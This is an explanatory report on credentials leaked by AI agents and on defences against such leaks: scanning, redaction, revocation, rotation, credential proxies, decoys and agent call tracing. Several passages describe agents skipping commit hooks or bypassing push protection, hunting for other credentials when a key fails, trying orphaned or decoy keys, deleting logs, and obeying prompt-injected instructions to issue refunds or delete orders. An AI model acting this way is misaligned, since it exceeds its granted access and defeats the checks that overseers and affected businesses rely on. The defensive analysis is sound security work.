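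GitGuardian published its own count on 9 November. The company searched everything people had pushed to GitHub since January 2025, including files they later deleted, and found 31,088 different credentials in 23,276 projects. Of these, 5,343 (17%) worked when GitGuardian detected them. This gives some support to Apiiro's main finding by showing that thousands of the saved secrets were real. Monthly leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October. GitGuardian said it didn't know why.

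Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to Apiiro's study that the tool had never removed secrets from what it saves, and that his team was looking at ways to do so. He argued that developers must have created the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code excludes the file from Git when creating it. The evidence is against this explanation. GitGuardian checked about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret inside a rule in the exact form that the permission prompt writes. In 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude co-authored a commit that changed the file. Cherny also recommended the secret scanning that GitHub and other hosts provide, but a scanner that relies on key formats would miss many of these passwords.

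### How scanners do on a benchmark

Gitleaks did much better in an academic test. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compared nine scanners on SecretBench, a dataset of 97,479 possible secrets from 818 public GitHub repositories. SecretBench's makers judged 15,084 of them to be real. Gitleaks found the most real secrets (88%), followed by the commercial scanner SpectralOps (67%) and TruffleHog (52%). GitHub's scanner found fewer but had the highest precision, with 75% of its alerts correct. Gitleaks came second on precision with 46%, so more than half of its alerts were wrong.

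Basak and colleagues traced the false alerts to overly general patterns and poor use of entropy. The misses came from faulty patterns, file types the scanner skipped and formats it had no rule for.

Gitleaks scored 88% on SecretBench but only 50% on Apiiro's files, probably mainly because SecretBench's candidates were collected using patterns. Passwords that no pattern describes never entered that dataset, while Apiiro's files contained many of them. Changes to the tools since 2023 may also explain part of the gap, as may the fact that one study counts secrets and the other counts files. For an agent's logs and settings, 50% looks like the more realistic guess.

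Language models can improve precision. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues used patterns to find candidate secrets in the same 818 repositories, then had a language model judge each one. Their best model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fine-tuned for this task, reached an F1 score of 0.985. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so both must be at least 97%.

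That recall covers only the candidates passed to the model. If the patterns skip a password, the model never receives it, so this design removes false alerts but doesn't find the secrets that Apiiro's study is about. Running a language model on all the text would avoid this problem but cost much more. The score may also drop on text unlike the code in the dataset, such as a support agent's notes. Still, the model is small enough for a company to run on its own machines, which avoids sending suspected secrets to another company.

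### Where the scan runs

A scan in the code editor can catch a key within seconds of someone typing it. It usually shows a warning, which a person may notice. A coding agent often writes files without using the editor, so it may never receive the warning.

A pre-commit hook is a script that Git runs before it accepts a commit. If the hook finds a key and rejects the commit, the key never enters the project's history. ironPeak, a security consultancy, recommends a hook that rejects any commit that includes agents' folders, such as .claude and .cursor. But each developer has to install the hook, and anyone can skip it by adding one option to the commit command. An agent can also skip it, and might do so because it treats the failed commit as a technical obstacle.

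Scanning at push is harder to avoid, because it runs on the server that hosts the code. GitHub's version, called push protection, searches pushed commits for supported key formats. If it finds one, it rejects the whole push and names the file and line. The developer can remove the key, or let the push through by giving a reason, such as that the key is used in tests. An agent using the developer's login could in principle give such a reason itself. Organisations can prevent this by requiring a second person to approve each exception.

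Each false alert from push protection stops someone's work, so it favours formats that a scanner can recognise reliably. A password that someone made up usually gets through. Blocking the settings file in Apiiro's study by name catches some of what push protection misses. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* describes both approaches. GitLab's equivalent of push protection reads the content of every push, so it can recognise an access token by its prefix. A separate rule rejects any push that adds a file with the settings file's name, whatever the file contains, so it would stop Kettle2026! as well.

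The file-name rule also has gaps. It checks only new files, so later changes to a settings file already in a project go through. If an administrator sets the rule for a group of projects, it covers only new projects, and each existing one needs its own rule. The rule also blocks every copy of the file, although only about 1% of those that Apiiro examined contained a secret. Blocking the others does little harm, because nobody is supposed to publish the file anyway.

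Many teams also scan in the build pipeline, the automatic steps that test new code. In most setups the pipeline starts after the push, so the server already has the key, although ironPeak suggests pipeline scanning as a way to catch secrets before they reach the server. The scan is still worthwhile because it can use slower tests and doesn't depend on anyone's laptop.

Scanning the history finds keys in old commits, including keys in files that have since been deleted. GitLab notes that hundreds of the secrets in Apiiro's study existed only in old commits. A team should repeat the scan whenever the scanner gets new rules, because a key it missed two years ago might match today.

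None of these scans covers text that leaves by another route. A developer can publish a package to the npm registry from a laptop without pushing to GitHub. In April 2026, the security company Lakera searched about 46,500 published packages and found Claude Code's settings file in 428 of them, 33 of which had credentials in the file. GitGuardian found another 613 secrets in public images on Docker Hub, where people share ready-to-run software, and one Cloudflare token appeared in 559 versions of the same image. A company that publishes packages or images needs to scan the finished product as well as the code.

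### Scanning an agent's live output

Most of what a support agent writes never goes into Git. A company can protect this text with a filter that redacts secrets, replacing each one with a label such as "[order key removed]" and letting the rest through. The filter can sit in front of the model, the logs or the person who reads the agent's messages.

Redaction helps most before text reaches the model, because a model can't repeat a key it never received. If the filter removes the order key from an error message, the agent can still paste the message into an internal note, and the colleague who investigates still learns what went wrong. Some tasks need the real value, such as logging in to a database. For these, the program around the model can put the value back when it carries out the tool call.

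A filter at that point doesn't cover everything an agent program sends. Sonar's *your secrets are leaking to ai coding agents* describes a test of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. A researcher put a fake API key and database password in a configuration file and recorded the agent's network traffic. The agent was uploading developers' entire code repositories to cloud storage, and both values appeared in the traffic unredacted. Sonar has a commercial interest in this subject because it sells tools that check code, but other companies can repeat the test by planting fake keys and checking where they appear.

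A company that scans its own output has an advantage over one that scans public code, because it already knows many of its secrets. The filter can load the current values from the secrets manager and search for exactly those. GitHub's build service hides secrets in its logs this way. With exact matching, a secret doesn't need a prefix or high entropy to be found, so the filter finds Kettle2026! as easily as an AWS key. It misses values that nobody has registered, such as the shop's order key. It can also delete ordinary words that match short, common passwords. If a password is "summer", the filter will remove that word from every message about the summer sale. The filter also holds a copy of every secret it looks for, so attackers have a reason to break into it.

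Many agents send their replies in small pieces as the model produces them, so a key can arrive split across several pieces, none of which looks suspicious alone. To catch a key of 40 characters, the filter has to hold back the latest 39 characters until more text arrives. If the model writes 200 characters a second, the reader waits about 0.2 seconds longer. A private key can be around 1,700 characters long, so catching one this way would delay every message by more than eight seconds. It is better to watch for the standard line that opens a private key and hold back text only after that line appears.

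Encoding can also hide a secret. Base64, a common way to write data as plain characters, turns "summer" into "c3VtbWVy". Adding a space in front changes the whole result to "IHN1bW1lcg==", so a filter has to decode such text before searching it. Chen and colleagues describe a skill whose developer had stored a client secret in Base64, which anyone who installed the skill could decode. A scanner can undo standard encodings, but a model following a hidden instruction can write a key backwards or one letter per line. Redaction is therefore much better at stopping accidental leaks than at stopping an attacker who knows about the filter.

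To check a screenshot, the filter first has to convert the image to text. The conversion easily confuses the digit 0 with the letter O, and one wrong character makes an exact match or a checksum fail. The filter could allow for an error or two, or hold any image that contains words such as "API key" until a person reviews it. Since reading an image is slow, the best time to check it is before the agent uploads it.

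Pattern matching on a short message takes milliseconds. Asking a language model to check the message or testing a key with its service can take a second or more, which a customer in a live chat would notice. It therefore makes sense to run the fast checks before a message goes out and the slow ones on the logged copy a little later. A key that only the slow checks catch has already leaked, but the company finds out the same day and can cancel it.

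### A thousand false alerts a day

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 outputs a day, and 20 of them contain a working secret. The scanner has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It finds 16 of the 20 secrets. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,980 outputs, which is about 1,000 false alerts. Only 16 of roughly 1,016 alerts are real, so the precision is 1.6%.

If each alert takes five minutes to check, the company needs about 85 hours of work a day, or more than ten full-time analysts. For half of the alerts to be real at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about one in 62,500. Checksums and exact matches might achieve that, but an entropy threshold won't, because many harmless strings look random.

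A validity test changes these numbers more than a better pattern would. Nearly every key that passes is real, so the company gets a short list it can act on immediately. But the test can't find the four secrets the scanner missed, and it can't confirm a key for a service it can't query.

That second gap may be large. HackerNoob Tips' *AI Coding Tools Are Doubling Secret Leak Rates* repeats a finding from GitGuardian's 2026 report that teams which rank secrets by validity alone miss 46% of the critical ones, because no automatic test can verify them. The exact figure may not apply elsewhere, since GitGuardian sells a product that ranks secrets by other signals too, and "critical" is its own rating. If it did apply to this example, the test would confirm about nine of the 16 secrets and leave the other seven among the unsettled alerts. If the test could also rule out half of the false alerts,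 that group would contain seven real secrets and about 500 false ones, for a precision of 1.4%, slightly worse than before.

Unconfirmed secrets can therefore still be dangerous. The shop's order key would be unconfirmed, and so would most database passwords, because many databases accept connections only from inside a company's network. The team can sort unconfirmed secrets by what each one appears to open and by who can read the place where it appeared. It can also merge repeated alerts, so that an analyst can dismiss 300 alerts about the same session identifier with one decision.

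## What must happen once a leaked credential is found?

Once a team knows that a leaked key is real, it has to disable the key. Revocation cancels a key, and rotation also replaces it with a new one. Either usually takes a few minutes of work, but many leaked keys remain valid years later, partly because nobody knows which programs would fail without them.

### The order of work

Suppose the shop's support agent pasted the order key into an internal note on 3 March, and a scanner finds it on 20 March. The shop should respond in this order:

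1. Find out who owns the key and what it opens. A developer set it up for the pilot project, and it can look up orders, read every customer's record and delete orders.
2. Revoke the key, along with any temporary tokens that someone has obtained with it.
3. Issue a new key that can only look up orders, and store it in the secrets manager.
4. Search the order system's logs for calls that the shop's own programs didn't make. The search should start on 3 March, when the key leaked.
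5. Remove the old key from the note, the logs, the agent's saved sessions and the configuration file.

The first step is to identify the leaked key's owner and what the key gives access to. If nobody can name the owner within a few minutes, knowing the access is enough to decide how urgent the remaining steps are. Sometimes the team has to issue a new key before revoking the old one, so that programs that depend on the old key keep running.

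A log search is still necessary after the key is revoked, because an intruder may have used the key to create other ways in that revocation doesn't close. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article by a GitGuardian employee, recommends looking for new keys, accounts and roles that date from the exposure. In October 2026, attackers used stolen application credentials from ConnectWise, which makes IT management software, to sign in to its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, they also planted new secrets set to expire in 2028. Those secrets would have kept working even if the stolen credentials had been cancelled.

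If a leaked key can read other secrets, those secrets are at risk too. Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report, covered in Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), found that attackers collected additional credentials in 52.2% of the intrusions that began with a valid account. The team has to repeat the five steps for every secret the leaked key could read.

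When its key stops working, an agent may look for another way to finish its task, whereas an ordinary program fails with an error. The coding assistant in NordLayer's case listed all the computer's environment variables when it couldn't find its usual configuration file. The shop should therefore pause the support agent before revoking the key, then restart it with the new one. Old sessions and memory files also need cleaning, because a later session might pick up the revoked key, fail and look for a workaround.

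### Why deleting the text isn't enough

Developers who notice a leaked key often delete it and commit the correction, but the key stays in the project's history, where finding it takes no special skill. GitGuardian tested this with ARTEX, an open-source framework from July 2026 in which language-model agents plan and run security tests. Attackers adopted it within weeks. GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, some of them in old commits and side branches. The agent began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials. In every run in which it investigated, it found eight of the nine, including an AWS key that the next commit had removed. The test covers only discovery, because the model refused to use what it found. GitGuardian also sells a product in this area, but the result isn't surprising, since the agent used the same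 Git commands that developers use every day.

A team can rewrite a project's history to remove the key, but this changes only its own copy. The old commits remain in forks, which are copies under other people's accounts, and in copies on colleagues' laptops. GitHub may also keep showing a removed commit to anyone who has its address until its staff clear the cache. The Japanese technology site @IT reports that forks of ARTEX survived after its code disappeared from GitHub in October 2026. By late November, the security company Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026).

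Revoking a leaked key makes every copy useless at once, including those nobody knows about. If an agent has handled the key, there may be copies in transcripts and in the model supplier's records, which the company using the agent can't edit. According to Infobae's summary, GitHub's documentation tells users to replace an exposed credential immediately and treats removing it from the repository's history as part of the cleanup.

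### How long leaked keys keep working

GitGuardian tracked secrets that it had found in public code and confirmed as working, and retested them in January 2026.

| Year found | Share still working |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

The secrets from 2025 were about half a year old on average, and 23% of them had already stopped working. Among those from 2022, which were three years older, only 36% had. If a similar share of the older secrets stopped working in their first half year, an owner who doesn't revoke a key in the first months seldom does so later.

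The figures cover only secrets that GitGuardian can test, and many of these may belong to hobby projects that their owners have forgotten. GitGuardian's chart also labels every secret that stopped working as "rotated", although some probably stopped because a trial ended or someone closed the account, so deliberate revocation may be even rarer than the table suggests. GitGuardian has emailed nearly 12 million warnings about such leaks to around 6 million people. Many of the owners had probably received one, so ignorance can't fully explain why so few secrets are revoked.

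Among GitGuardian's customers, long-lived secrets made up 60% of policy breaches, compared with 17% for internal leaks and 16% for duplicated secrets. The 60% is a share of breaches, not of all secrets, and it depends on the age limit each policy sets.

Even a company with large security teams can leave a stolen key active. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) reports that someone used stolen Microsoft credentials in mid-May 2026 to publish malicious packages. Microsoft removed the packages but, according to the security firm Cloudsmith and the analysis site OpenSourceMalware, never rotated the credentials. About a month later, the same attacker apparently used them to plant malware in 73 of Microsoft's repositories. Microsoft has confirmed only that it took some repositories offline to investigate. When GitHub disabled the repositories,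 automated builds at other companies failed because they relied on code stored there. If the researchers are right, not rotating the credentials led to a larger outage than rotating them would probably have caused.

### One key, four systems

GitGuardian says teams put off rotating credentials because they fear breaking something in production, and The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026) gives the same reason in its title. For example, suppose that since the pilot project, developers have reused the shop's order key in three other programs because it was already there and it worked.

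| Program | What it uses the key for | If the shop revokes the key at 10:00 on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Looking up orders | It can't answer the next ticket properly |
| Order-status page | Showing delivery dates | Customers get an error within seconds |
| Label printer in the warehouse | Fetching a batch of orders every hour | It prints nothing from 11:00 |
| Accounting export | Totalling orders on the first of the month | It fails on the first of next month |

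The developer on duty knows about the first two. If the warehouse sends 60 parcels an hour and takes three hours to trace its problem to the key, 180 parcels leave late. The accounting failure comes weeks later, when nobody is thinking about the key any more.

The developer knows that the outage will happen and that everyone will know who caused it, whereas the theft of customer records may never happen or may go unnoticed. Waiting is therefore more comfortable, even though a theft would do much more damage than late parcels. In an interview listed in Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), GitGuardian's chief executive Eric Fourrier says fear of blame leads people to hide mistakes. A developer who expects to be blamed for the leak has another reason to delete the line and tell nobody.

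The shop can avoid most of the outage by overlapping the old and new keys, provided the order system accepts two keys at once, as many cloud services do. The shop creates the new key, moves the four programs to it one by one, and revokes the old key once the logs show that no program still uses it. Because the accounting export runs only once a month, the developer has to look back over at least a month of calls to find every program that uses the key.

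The leaked key keeps working during the overlap, which could last hours or days. The shop can reduce the danger by removing permissions that none of the four programs needs, such as reading all customer records and deleting orders. If the order system allows it, the shop can also make the old key valid only from its own network addresses. The four programs then keep running, but an outsider with a copy of the key can do very little. If neither restriction is possible and the key is on the public internet, it is better to revoke it immediately and accept the late parcels. For a key in an internal note that twenty colleagues could read, a day's overlap seems reasonable.

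Later, the shop should give each program its own key. Revoking a key leaked by the support agent would then stop only that agent, and the developer would know this in advance.

### How fast attackers move

The most widely repeated figure for attackers' speed, five minutes, comes from Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026). An attacker's AI agent searched GitHub for leaked application secrets, and within five minutes of starting it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud service for storing secrets. When some of its requests failed, it corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later. Infobae points out that this was a single observed case, not an average.

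The agent seems likely to have been running on ARTEX, but press reports disagree. The GitGuardian employee's article places the case in a campaign built on ARTEX. The Italian site Cybersecurity360 writes that Microsoft attributed the case to agentic software in general, and that a different agent was involved. Microsoft's summary of the post names ARTEX as the tool that attackers used to search GitHub for such secrets, but it doesn't mention the five-minute case. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) covers Microsoft's longer ARTEX report of 25 November and lists the five-minute case separately, as involving "an AI agent". Which framework the agent used makes little difference to the owner of a leaked key. GitGuardian has catalogued about 45 attack frameworks of this kind, and all but four rely on general abilities such as running commands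 rather than on a dedicated secret scanner.

The five minutes also start when the agent begins searching, not when the secret leaks. By then, the secret could have been public for an hour or for three years. Once the search starts, a person who has to read an alert, find the owner and open a ticket will almost certainly be too late.

HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* describes a similar case, in which an intruder found working AWS keys in a public storage folder and had administrator access in under ten minutes. Sysdig, the security company that observed the case, inferred that the intruder had used AI because of traces such as references to account numbers that didn't exist. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that, according to Microsoft's Digital Defense Report, AI has cut some steps after a break-in from "days to minutes". Security companies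 publicise their fastest cases, so the typical intrusion is probably slower.

The ConnectWise attack shows how useful a working credential is to attackers. Their more than 151,000 password guesses on 327 accounts all failed, but with stolen application credentials they signed in more than 200 times in under four minutes. The security company Huntress later found sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 customers, with successful sign-ins at more than 300.

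An intrusion at the security company Barracuda in early November took longer. *Forty-four hours* (Kjoelen, 2026) is the company's own account. Barracuda had issued a cloud access key to an AI company for a project and didn't retire it when the work ended. In October, someone broke into the AI company's development systems and apparently found the key there. The attacker first used it on 1 November at 04:33 UTC, then reached about ten cloud accounts, using each secret it found to get to the next system. Barracuda recorded the last activity on 2 November at 23:31. Kjoelen calls this roughly 44 hours, though the two times are just under 43 hours apart.

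Black Engineer writes of 44 hours "before detection", but Kjoelen's figure runs from the first call to the last recorded activity, so it measures how long the intrusion lasted, not how long Barracuda took to notice it. Cimpanu (2026), in *Risky Bulletin*, more accurately describes a breach that lasted almost two days.

Barracuda couldn't have found this leak by scanning its own code, because the exposed copy was on another company's systems. An expiry date on the key, or a rule to cancel it when the contract ended, would have prevented the intrusion even if nobody had detected the leak. The same is true of GitGuardian's secrets from 2022, whose owners had more than three years to act. An attacker's speed matters most for new leaks, since revoking an old key at any point before the search would have been enough.

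### Automatic revocation and expiry

GitHub searches public code for the key formats of participating companies and notifies the company when it finds a match. Some companies then cancel the key automatically, while AWS restricts what the key can do. This works even if the owner never reads the alert, but it covers only recognisable formats in places that GitHub searches, so it would not find the shop's order key.

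Automatic revocation causes an outage when a running program depends on the key and can't get another. If the payment company cancelled the shop's payment key on a Saturday night, refunds would stop until someone installed a new one. The shop can avoid this by keeping a second valid key in its secrets manager and having the agent's program fetch it when the first fails. The second key must not be in the same file as the first, because a leak of that file would expose both.

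Scheduled rotation replaces a key at fixed intervals, whether or not anyone knows of a leak. With a 90-day schedule, a key that leaks at a random moment still works for 45 days on average. This is far too slow to stop an attacker who needs five minutes, but such a schedule would have disabled all of the 2022 secrets long ago, and probably Barracuda's key. Rotation also gives a team practice. A shop that has replaced its order key four times this year knows which programs use it, so it can revoke the key in an emergency with much less fear.

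Short-lived tokens follow the same idea with a much shorter interval. A program proves its identity, receives a token that works for perhaps an hour, and requests a new one when it expires. Such a token is useless by the time anyone finds it in an old commit or transcript, but the short lifetime offers much less protection during a live attack. An attacker who obtains a one-hour token at a random moment and needs five minutes will have enough time in 55 of 60 cases, or about 92%. The program also needs a lasting way to prove its identity, and if that is a stored password or refresh token, the shop has to protect it like any other long-lived secret.

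Managed identities remove the need for a stored secret. The cloud provider identifies the running program and issues short-lived tokens to it, so the developer has no secret to paste into a file. According to Cybersecurity360, Microsoft recommends managed identities over application secrets wherever a service supports them. Many outside services don't support them, and a small shop's own order system probably wouldn't either.

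Malicious code on the same machine can request these tokens too. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two infected versions of Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. The code copied stored secrets and tried to request new tokens for managed identities, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026). StepSecurity, one of the companies that caught it, found no confirmation that any of the requests succeeded, but warns that rotating stored secrets doesn't cancel tokens the cloud provider has already issued. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder argues that a machine that can request new tokens is itself a credential. He recommends deleting build machines after each job, having their credentials expire within the hour and blocking connections to unapproved addresses.

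### A proxy that holds the key

A credential proxy is a separate program that holds a key and adds it to the agent's requests. The support agent asks the proxy for order 5512 without sending any key. The proxy checks that the request comes from the agent and that the agent is allowed to look up orders. It then adds the order key and passes the request on. Before returning the answer, it removes any trace of the key.

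This only works if the agent can't read the proxy's memory or files. In June 2026, Microsoft described a weakness in Claude Code's tool for automated work on GitHub. Claude Code removed secrets from the environment of commands the agent ran, but the agent's file-reading tool had no such protection and could read the model's API key. Anthropic has since blocked this route. Hiding a key from an agent on the same machine is hard because every tool needs its own protection. It is safer to run the proxy on another machine, or at least under an account the agent can't use.

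A proxy also makes rotation easier. If all four of the shop's programs reach the order system through it, the developer can replace the key in one place without changing the programs. But the proxy becomes a valuable target for attackers, and if it fails, all four programs lose access to the order system. A proxy also protects only against theft of the key. The thirty fraudulent refunds from the prompt-injection example would pass through it like any others, unless it limited how many refunds the agent could request.

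### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, looks like a real key but grants no access. When someone tries to use it, the company that issued it sends an alert. No legitimate program needs the decoy, so almost every alert deserves attention, unlike those from the scanners, which produce a thousand false alerts a day.

Decoys should work particularly well against attacking agents, which try nearly everything they find. Microsoft's report of 25 November, as summarised by @IT, recommends decoy credentials, fake servers and deliberately slow responses. It lists less attack traffic and highly accurate detection as results, though @IT gives no numbers for either. Amazon has caught such agents with fake language-model services, which received requests from agents running on ARTEX between 3 October and 5 November, according to Black Engineer. The requests included the attackers' own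 campaign records. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers today's attack frameworks noisy and easy to detect, but thinks future ones may be built for stealth.

A decoy doesn't protect the real keys next to it. An intruder who tries the real order key first may never touch the decoy, and an alert that waits in a queue until Monday won't stop a five-minute theft. The shop can set up its system so that any use of a decoy automatically revokes every real key stored in the same place. Decoy alerts are rarely false, so the risk of an unnecessary outage is small.

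The shop's own agents could also set off the alarm. NIST warns that agents may pick up orphaned credentials, and a support agent that finds a decoy in a configuration file might try it. The shop would then know that its agent will use credentials nobody gave it, even though no outsider has broken in.

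## What should be recorded about an agent's API calls?

To investigate a leaked key, the shop has to find the calls that its own programs didn't make. It therefore needs records of its programs' calls that are detailed enough to tell the support agent's calls from everyone else's. An ordinary server log often records only the time, network address and status code of each request, so a fraudulent refund looks the same as a proper one.

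### One refund, field by field

Here is a full record of the API call that refunded the broken kettle, with invented values.

| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | support-agent, 3.2 | Which program made the call, and with which prompt, model and code? |
| Acts for | Customer 20417 | At whose request? |
| Task | Ticket 8830 | What was the agent working on? |
| Credential | payment-key-07 | Which key must the shop revoke if something is wrong? |
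| Tool | issue_refund | Which function did the model request? |
| Arguments | Order 5512, 45.00 euros | How much, and for which order? |
| Target | Payment company's API, "create refund" | Which system received the request? |
| Result | Success, refund R-3391 | Did the refund go through, and where can the shop look it up? |
| Time | 9 March 2026, 14:02:11.480 UTC, 430 milliseconds | When did the call start, and how long did it take? |
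| Trace ID | 7c1e9a04d2b85f3360ae41c7f29b8d15 | Which other steps belong to the same run? |
| Span ID | 3fa2c81b07de4496 | Which step is this? |
| Parent span ID | 91b0e65d2c7a38f4 | Which step led directly to this one? |

The credential field contains the key's name, because recording the key itself would be another leak. The record includes the version because a new prompt or model can change how the agent behaves. If odd refunds begin on the day version 3.3 goes live, the shop can check that version's changes first.

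No field records the agent's reason for the refund. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that such records can be used to reconstruct an agent's path but don't expose the model's private reasoning. The best evidence of the cause is usually the text the model had just read, in this case the ticket.

### How a trace links the steps

A trace is the linked record of all the steps in one agent run, and each step is a span. The kettle refund could produce this trace:

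```
invoke_agent support-agent
├── chat                       model requests order 5512
├── execute_tool get_order
│   └── API call               order system returns the order
├── chat                       model requests a refund
├── execute_tool issue_refund
│   └── API call               payment company refunds 45 euros
├── chat                       model writes a reply
└── execute_tool post_reply
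    └── MCP request            helpdesk server posts the reply
```

When the run starts, the agent's program generates a random trace ID. Each step gets its own span ID and records the span ID of its parent, the step above it. The record in the table is the second API call, so its parent is the issue_refund span. In the prompt-injection example, thirty refunds would appear under a single ticket in one trace. Without the trace ID, they would look like thirty separate refunds, each of a normal size.

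When a step calls another system, the program sends the trace ID and its own span ID with the request so the other system can attach its spans to the same trace. Web requests usually carry these IDs in a header. Under a finalised proposal to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), MCP requests carry them in the message's _meta field. According to OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, this lets the same method work for remote servers and for servers on the agent's own machine. If the helpdesk's server ignores the field, the trace ends at the request, and any spans the server produces belong to a separate trace.

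### An unfinished standard

The names in the diagram come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's name, ID and version, the model and the conversation. Its *MCP* adds fields for the MCP method, session and resource. The list for an agent run has no field for the credential or the person the agent acts for, so the shop has to add both.

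OpenTelemetry marks all of its fields specific to generative AI as "Development", which means they may still change. Only a few general fields, such as the server's address and the type of error, are stable. In June 2026, the project moved its conventions for generative AI and MCP into a separate repository, and Wang found no official release there as of 21 August.

This causes trouble because two agents in the same company can use different names for the same thing. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing tools to keep sending the old names by default and to offer the newest ones as an option. An alert that searches for a new name would then find nothing, with no error message. OpenObserve similarly warns that an MCP tool's name belongs in gen_ai.tool.name, and that the plausible alternative mcp.tool.name isn't in the conventions. Wang advises teams to pin the version they use and test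 what their agents send.

Each agent framework also needs code that produces the spans the conventions describe. Greptime (2026) shows a Python package for OpenAI's models that a developer can switch on with one line. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic added trace export for Claude agents in October, as a public beta. Less common frameworks may have no such code. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that supporting each new framework takes substantial engineering time, and describes a trial in which AI agents write much of the code and engineers review it.

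### Four places to collect records

The shop can collect records in the agent framework, at a gateway that forwards requests, at the point where traffic leaves its network, or in the system that receives the call. Each location misses different information.

| Collection point | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Model calls, tool calls, arguments and the task behind them | What a script does after the agent starts it; use of a stolen key elsewhere |
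| MCP or API gateway | Requests that pass through it, the identity behind them and any refusals | Local tools, planning steps and requests that go around it |
| Network exit | Destination, time and amount of data for traffic leaving the network | The content of encrypted requests; traffic inside the network |
| Target's audit log | Operations on that system, whoever made them | The ticket, the prompt and calls to other systems |

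Suppose the support agent also has a tool for running scripts. A hidden instruction in a ticket gets the agent to read the order key from the configuration file and delete 40 orders with a script. The framework records that the agent ran a script, but not necessarily the 40 requests the script sent. The gateway has no record, because the script called the order system directly. The network exit has none either, because the order system is on the shop's own network. Only the order system's log is sure to show the deletions, and it lists them under a key that three other programs also use.

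The shop could find these deletions by comparing the order system's log with the gateway's. If all legitimate calls go through the gateway, every deletion in the order system's log should have a matching gateway record, and these 40 don't. The comparison is much easier if both logs contain the trace ID, since matching by time is guesswork when four programs send requests in the same second. The shop could also prevent calls from bypassing the gateway by keeping the order key only in the gateway, which would then work like the credential proxy described earlier.

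A gateway is probably the easiest place to start recording calls. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway*, which advertises the company's gateway, says developers only need to point their programs at it. The gateway then logs each tool call with the identity used and whether the call succeeded, failed or broke a policy. Snowflake also promises details of every tool called by any agent, but a gateway can log only the calls that pass through it. Wang, whose company TrueFoundry sells a competing gateway, says that a gateway alone doesn't provide a complete agent trace.

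Many target systems log changes but not reads, although a theft of customer data would show up as reads. AWS's audit service, for example, doesn't log reads of individual stored files unless the customer turns this on. MCP servers may have no log at all. The monitoring company Elastic says these servers have no built-in monitoring, so whoever runs the helpdesk's server would have to add it.

### Records the agent can't change

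An agent that can run commands can often edit files on its machine, including its own logs. Even without an attack, an agent told to free up disk space might delete last month's logs because they are large and look unimportant. The agent's written summary of its work is even weaker evidence than these logs, because the model can leave things out.

The framework should therefore send each span to another machine as soon as the step ends, using a credential that can add records but not change or delete them. This protects the records already sent, but an attacker who takes over the agent's program can still send false spans, or none, from then on. The gateway and the target system write their own records, which the attacker could change only by breaking into those systems too.

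The log server can also make tampering visible with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text, and each entry's hash depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two texts. If someone deletes a refund from the middle of the log, the next hash no longer matches. An intruder who controls the log server could recalculate all the later hashes, so the shop should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system.

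### When an agent uses a person's login

Suppose Lena, who works in the shop's support team, asks an AI assistant on her laptop to close old tickets. The assistant uses her helpdesk login, so the helpdesk's log shows that Lena closed 200 tickets. If 50 of them should have stayed open, the log doesn't show which of those the assistant closed and which Lena closed herself. The network address doesn't help, because both work from the same laptop. Lena might be blamed for the assistant's mistakes, and a dishonest employee could blame the assistant for something they did themselves.

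The best remedy is to give the agent its own identity and a token that names both the user and the agent. OAuth, the most common standard for delegated access, has an extension that lists Lena as the token's subject and the assistant as its actor. The helpdesk also has to write both names to its log. A name that the program declares for itself is less reliable. In Snowflake's example configuration for the coding agent OpenCode, the agent's name is a line in a settings file, and anyone who can edit the file can change the name.

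A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, suggests that few companies have solved this problem. In January 2026, the CSA asked 228 IT and security professionals online how clearly their organisations could distinguish the actions of AI agents from those of people. Only 32% answered "very clearly" (Baron, 2026, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*). The headline of the CSA's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), refers to the other 68% but omits the word "very", which changes the meaning because the 68% can include people who can usually tell the difference.

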